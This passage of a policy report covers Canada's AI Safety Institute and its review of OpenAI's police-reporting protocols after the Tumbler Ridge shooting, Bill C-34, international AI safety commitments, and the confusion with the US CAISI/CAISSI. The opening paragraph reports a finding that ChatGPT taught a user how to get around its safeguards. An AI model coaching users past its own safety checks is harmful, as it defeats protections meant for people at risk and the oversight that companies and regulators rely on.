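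If ChatGPT was teaching a user to get around its safeguards, as Follman found, a better rule about calling the police would not have been enough, because the system might never have flagged the conversations. A review limited to OpenAI's protocols could miss this problem, while tests of the model might find it. Follman also asked OpenAI whether its systems had ever flagged the second account, and the company declined to answer. The institute would need that answer to judge whether OpenAI's detection works.

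Unlike the institute, courts can compel the release of such records. The news site The Logic reported on 4 December 2026, in *OpenAI pledges stronger safety protocols*, that a US judge had ordered the release of ChatGPT records in litigation over the shooting.

### What the law allows

No Canadian law appears to let the institute force a company to hand over information or stop it from releasing a model. Solomon's account of negotiating with OpenAI is consistent with this. The institute can publish criticism or advise the minister to act, and the threat of legislation gives companies a reason to cooperate.

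The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act would have put binding rules on some AI systems, but it never became law. It was stuck in a parliamentary committee when the institute opened in November 2024, and it lapsed two months later when the session of Parliament ended.

On 10 June 2026 the government introduced a different bill, C-34, the Safe Social Media Act. It would directly require companies that run chatbots to reduce the risk of harmful content and, according to JURIST's *Canada moves to regulate social media and AI chatbots* (2026), to report their criteria for alerting the police when a user may hurt someone. JURIST describes this part of the bill as a direct response to Tumbler Ridge.

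A new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission of Canada, would have the enforcement powers. It could audit and inspect companies, order them to comply and impose penalties, according to Digital Watch's *Canada introduces Safe Social Media Act targeting online harms and AI chatbots*. The penalties could reach C$10 million or 3% of a company's global revenue, whichever is greater, and the maximum for offences would be C$20 million or 5%, according to the law firm Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance*. For a company with C$20 billion in global revenue, 3% would be C$600 million, six times the total the government has promised the institute.

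The Commission could therefore demand much of what the institute had to negotiate for. Digital Watch's list of powers does not include approving a model before its release, so a developer could still launch one without asking the government. The Commission would also take time to set up. The law firm Torys (2026) notes that the cabinet must first choose a responsible minister and appoint the members, and that the public must have a chance to comment on every regulation the Commission makes.

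### Voluntary research or binding rules

When François-Philippe Champagne launched the institute as industry minister, he argued that people need to feel AI is safe before they will use it, and that wider use would make the economy more productive. A research body can build that trust without adding costs for companies. Solomon's argument is more about timing. He told senators that "we have to get good information to make good law", and warned after Tumbler Ridge that "hard cases make bad laws".

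Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told BetaKit that a low mandatory threshold for reporting chatbot users to the police could harm privacy, and compared it to asking Google to monitor people's emails. The technology commentator Amber Mac rejected the comparison because chatbots are designed to be agreeable and persuasive. Mac has a point, since an email service does not reply to its users or encourage them, but this difference is a stronger argument for regulating what chatbots say than for reporting more of their users.

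David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, wants national rules on when AI companies must contact the police. He told reporters that companies "cannot be trusted to set their own reporting thresholds", especially when they face no consequences for missing them. Taylor Owen, who directs a centre on media and technology at McGill University and advises the government on online safety, objected to using the threat of regulation to make companies regulate themselves. "In my view, regulation is needed to ensure compliance, not to incentivize it," Owen told Osman.

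The OpenAI case supports Eby and Owen on access. Solomon wanted information before making law, but the institute had to negotiate for it with a company that had an interest in what the law would be. A narrow power to demand records would have solved this problem without settling what the rules on chatbots should be. It also would not have raised Geist's concern, because inspecting a company's criteria does not force it to report more people. Bill C-34 partly provides this access by making companies disclose their criteria.

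Some supporters of binding rules think the bill is only a start. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, of the advocacy group Artificial Intelligence Governance and Safety Canada, considers it a good first step whose effect will depend on the details, according to rdnewsNOW's *AI safety advocates say bill a good first step on regulation* (2026). The computer scientist Kevin Leyton-Brown wants the government to do more about chatbots that flatter their users.

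A regulator would still need technical expertise to tell whether a company's safeguards work, and the institute could supply it. In the national AI strategy, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada promises both online safety laws and stronger "national AI safety capabilities", so the government does not seem to treat research and regulation as alternatives.

### The UK partnership and the autumn declarations

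On 13 October 2026 Canada and the United Kingdom renewed a partnership on AI security that dates from May 2024. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) commits the Canadian institute and the UK AI Security Institute to keep working together. The two governments plan to share information about the abilities and risks of the most advanced models and to compare methods of testing them. Sensitive reports can go through the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that also includes the United States, Australia and New Zealand. The two countries will also work on technical standards that both can recognise.

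The most useful part for the institute could be the plan for "exploring staff exchanges and coordinated evaluation activities". Staff who spent time at the UK institute could learn how to run large tests, and a coordinated evaluation could let Canada help test models it would struggle to access alone. But the wording commits neither country to either activity, and the announcement sets no budget or dates. The Cabinet Office describes the partnership as combining Canada's strengths in research with the UK's expertise in testing and evaluation. The two institutes have already divided work this way on the Alignment Project, which the UK leads while Canada pays for researchers.

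Canada made other commitments on advanced AI that autumn. Solomon convened a meeting of ministers from like-minded countries on 18 September, and three days later Prime Minister Mark Carney signed the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models at the United Nations. The UK announcement mentions both events but mentions no role for the institute in either.

The commitment closest to the institute's work is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which Canada announced on 9 November. Five other countries and ten AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere, have signed it. The companies have agreed to allow some independent testing of their models, give early warning of problems and shut systems down when things go wrong. *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* (Scott, 2026) notes that the US and Chinese governments, Google and Meta have not signed,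 and that it is unclear how anyone will enforce the promises. The article does not mention the institute.

The institute would be a natural choice for some of this independent testing, and the companies' promise could help it get the kind of access it had to negotiate with OpenAI. Testing Cohere would be more awkward. Scott links to a BetaKit story about Canada investing up to $1.6 billion in the company, and the institute is part of the department responsible for helping Canadian industry grow.

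## How two governments came to use the name CAISI

Canada was using the acronym CAISI by November 2024. The United States adopted the same acronym in June 2025, when it renamed its own AI safety institute. By October 2026 it had renamed that body again, as CAISSI, so the two acronyms were identical for about sixteen months. CAISI still appears in US documents from that period.

### How the letters came to match

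The US body is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that works on measurement and technical standards. On 29 May 2025, the Trump administration was planning to call it the Center for AI Safety and Leadership, or CAISL, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership*. On 3 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick instead announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. "Standards" kept the S from "Safety", and replacing "Leadership" with "Innovation" made the acronym CAISI, the same as the Canadian institute's.

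| Letter | Canadian institute | US centre from June 2025 | US centre by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | Canadian | Center | Center |
| A | Artificial | Artificial | Advancing |
| I | Intelligence | Intelligence | Innovation |
| S | Safety | Standards | Standards |
| S | – | – | Super |
| I | Institute | Innovation | Intelligence |

Neither Axios nor Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* mentions Canada, so neither report shows that US officials considered the Canadian name. Some officials probably knew it, since both bodies belonged to the Network. But "center", "standards" and "innovation" are ordinary words for a US government office, so coincidence is the simplest explanation.

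### Dropping the word "safety"

People disagreed about how much the 2025 change meant. Carvao (2025) called it "no accident" and saw a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability, towards speed and global competition. Brad Carson, the president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, saw it as continuing the institute's core mission under a new name. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, also quotes him as saying that the next challenge was to give the centre enough resources and authority.

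Lutnick's statement supports Carvao. He complained that people had used national security as a cover for "censorship and regulations", and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. The centre's list of duties is closer to Carson's view. It would still write guidance, test models and make voluntary agreements with developers. The draft Axios described also kept largely the same responsibilities.

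The centre's duties did change in one important way, though. Nextgov reported that it would now represent the United States against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". The office that tests AI models for danger must therefore also argue against other countries' rules for them. Carson was right that the testing would continue, but the new duty changed the centre's priorities, and would have done so even if the centre had kept "safety" in its name.

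The US centre also has a narrower focus than the Canadian institute. Its mandate is to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as those in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The Canadian institute's remit includes systems that may hinder human oversight, and fraud and impersonation using synthetic content. The US institute had also been interested in synthetic content under President Joe Biden. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, spoke in 2024 about watermarks that would help people tell real content from fake.

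### From CAISI to CAISSI

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". The order covers websites, reports, letters and policy documents (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than people. The order uses it for everything US law already defines as artificial intelligence, so the centre's new name does not mean it works only on systems far more capable than people.

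NIST had changed the title of its general AI page to *Super intelligence* by the following day. The date of the centre's own change is less clear, but Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) used its new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, on 12 October. The first A and I now stand for "Advancing Innovation" instead of "artificial intelligence", which lets the centre keep most of its acronym while obeying the order.

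The center's assigned tasks have hardly changed. The Commerce Department's 2025 list, as SSTI reproduced it, began with guidelines for the security of "AI systems". The current list on NIST's page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, begins the same way but with "SI systems" instead. The older list named NIST's Information Technology Laboratory as a partner in developing voluntary standards, while the current one mentions only NIST staff.

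The old acronym will not disappear quickly. Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026) notes that the order does not require agencies to change documents they have already issued. In November, NIST's page for CAISSI still had a news item with "CAISI" in its headline.

Congress could also bring the old name back. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee advanced a bill in June 2026 to establish the centre in law and authorise its funding. Trump's order does not apply to statutes, and Representative Ted Lieu has said Congress will not adopt "SI" as a general term for AI. If the bill passed with "AI Standards and Innovation" in the centre's title, the US and Canadian acronyms could match again.

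### How the two bodies differ

| | Canadian institute | US centre |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | ISED, the industry department | NIST, in the Commerce Department |
| Mandate | Advance the science of AI safety so that governments can understand and act on the risks | Be industry's main government contact for testing, assess national security risks and represent US interests abroad |
| Main work | University grants, NRC projects and joint tests | Evaluations of US and foreign models, and help with voluntary standards |
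| Funding | C$50 million over five years from 2024, and another C$50 million promised in 2026 | US$10 million a year |
| Dealings with companies | A memorandum with Cohere and negotiations over OpenAI's protocols | Voluntary agreements with developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic |

The US figure comes from ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story that puts the centre's budget at about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Axios suggested in 2025 that funding would be a better guide than the name to how much the administration cared about AI safety, and by that measure the centre is not a high priority. The Canadian institute's budget could even be larger than the US centre's if it spends its new C$50 million over five years, although much of its original money is for outside researchers.

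The US centre has nevertheless published more about particular models. *CAISI Letter* (2026), a June letter from Senator Budd's office, cites the centre's May evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model. The centre later assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers, so the US centre and the Canadian institute could each test it without Z.ai's help.

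The US centre then stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Collin Burns was the centre's director for less than a week in April 2026. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head, as Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*.

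Reuters, citing The Information, reported that in October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. Two former officials later told the Associated Press that the White House had asked staff to report to it informally. Critics worry that the White House could change or tone down the centre's findings to suit the tech industry, while others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and influence. The Canadian institute sits in a minister's department, so it is not independent of politicians either.

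The two bodies could also disagree over regulation. The Canadian institute's work on OpenAI was meant to inform regulation, whereas the US centre is supposed to resist foreign rules it considers burdensome for US companies. Canada's Bill C-34 would apply to some of those companies, though the centre's mandate does not mention Canada or the bill. Anyone who confused the two bodies could attribute one government's position to the other.

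### The French name, and "safety" or "security"

The Canadian institute's French acronym is ICSIA, which fits *Institut canadien de la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle*. The contact address on ISED's web page contains both acronyms. Because the French acronym is different, French news can use CAISI for the US centre without much risk of confusion. 24matins' *Le patron des standards IA aux États-Unis s'en va* (2026) does so in its report on Fall's departure.

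French creates a different problem, because *sécurité* can mean either safety or security. In English, AI safety usually includes accidents and unintended behaviour, while security suggests protection against hackers, criminals or hostile states. The Government of Canada's English launch release calls the body a safety institute except when it quotes François-Philippe Champagne, who calls it "the Canadian Institute for Artificial Intelligence Security". His wording is probably a translation from French, so it isn't good evidence that the minister had a different mission in mind.

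The United Kingdom deliberately made the same switch in 2025, renaming its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, according to the Wikipedia article *Artificial intelligence safety institute*. The acronym AISI stayed the same, and a French translation could use *sécurité* for both names. The Network also dropped "safety" from its name, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. ISED's web page still uses the Network's original name, but it also describes the first meeting in November 2024 as if it were still going on.

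### Mix-ups and how to avoid them

The mistaken claim that Elissa Strome runs the Canadian institute probably came from confusing it with the CIFAR programme, not with the US centre. The error is fairly harmless, though it could send a journalist to the wrong person.

Reuters, ABC News and Roll Call all make clear whether they mean the Canadian or the US body, mostly by giving its full name and its department or country. A search for "CAISI" alone can bring up both, so some people probably confuse them, but it is unclear how often.

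Adding the country is the easiest way to avoid confusing the two bodies. The OECD does this in the title of *Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI Canada)* (2026), an entry in its database of AI policies. The U.S. Department of Commerce put "U.S." before the centre's name when it announced the 2025 change, and "U.S. CAISI" works the same way. But the OECD's description still makes the Canadian institute sound more like the US centre than it is, because it lists technical evaluation, testing methods and international coordination as the institute's core activities and leaves out its university grants.

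If a writer doesn't name the country, readers may be able to tell from the date which CAISI is meant. An article from March 2025 that mentions CAISI must mean the Canadian institute, because the US body was still called the AI Safety Institute then.

In "CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2", the old headline on NIST's page, "CAISI" means the US centre, because NIST does not run the Canadian one. The subject also suggests the US centre, whose mandate includes assessing the AI systems of "adversary" countries. The date alone can't identify the body, since both were using the acronym in the summer of 2026.

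An April 2026 report that CAISI was looking into OpenAI would be harder to attribute, because both bodies deal with that company. If the article mentions Evan Solomon or the Tumbler Ridge shooting, "CAISI" refers to the Canadian institute. If it is about testing whether an OpenAI model can help make chemical weapons, the US centre is much more likely. With neither clue, the reader would need to find the original announcement.

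The "CAISI Research Program" is always Canadian because it is CIFAR's grant programme. The "CAISI Research Blog" belongs to the US centre.
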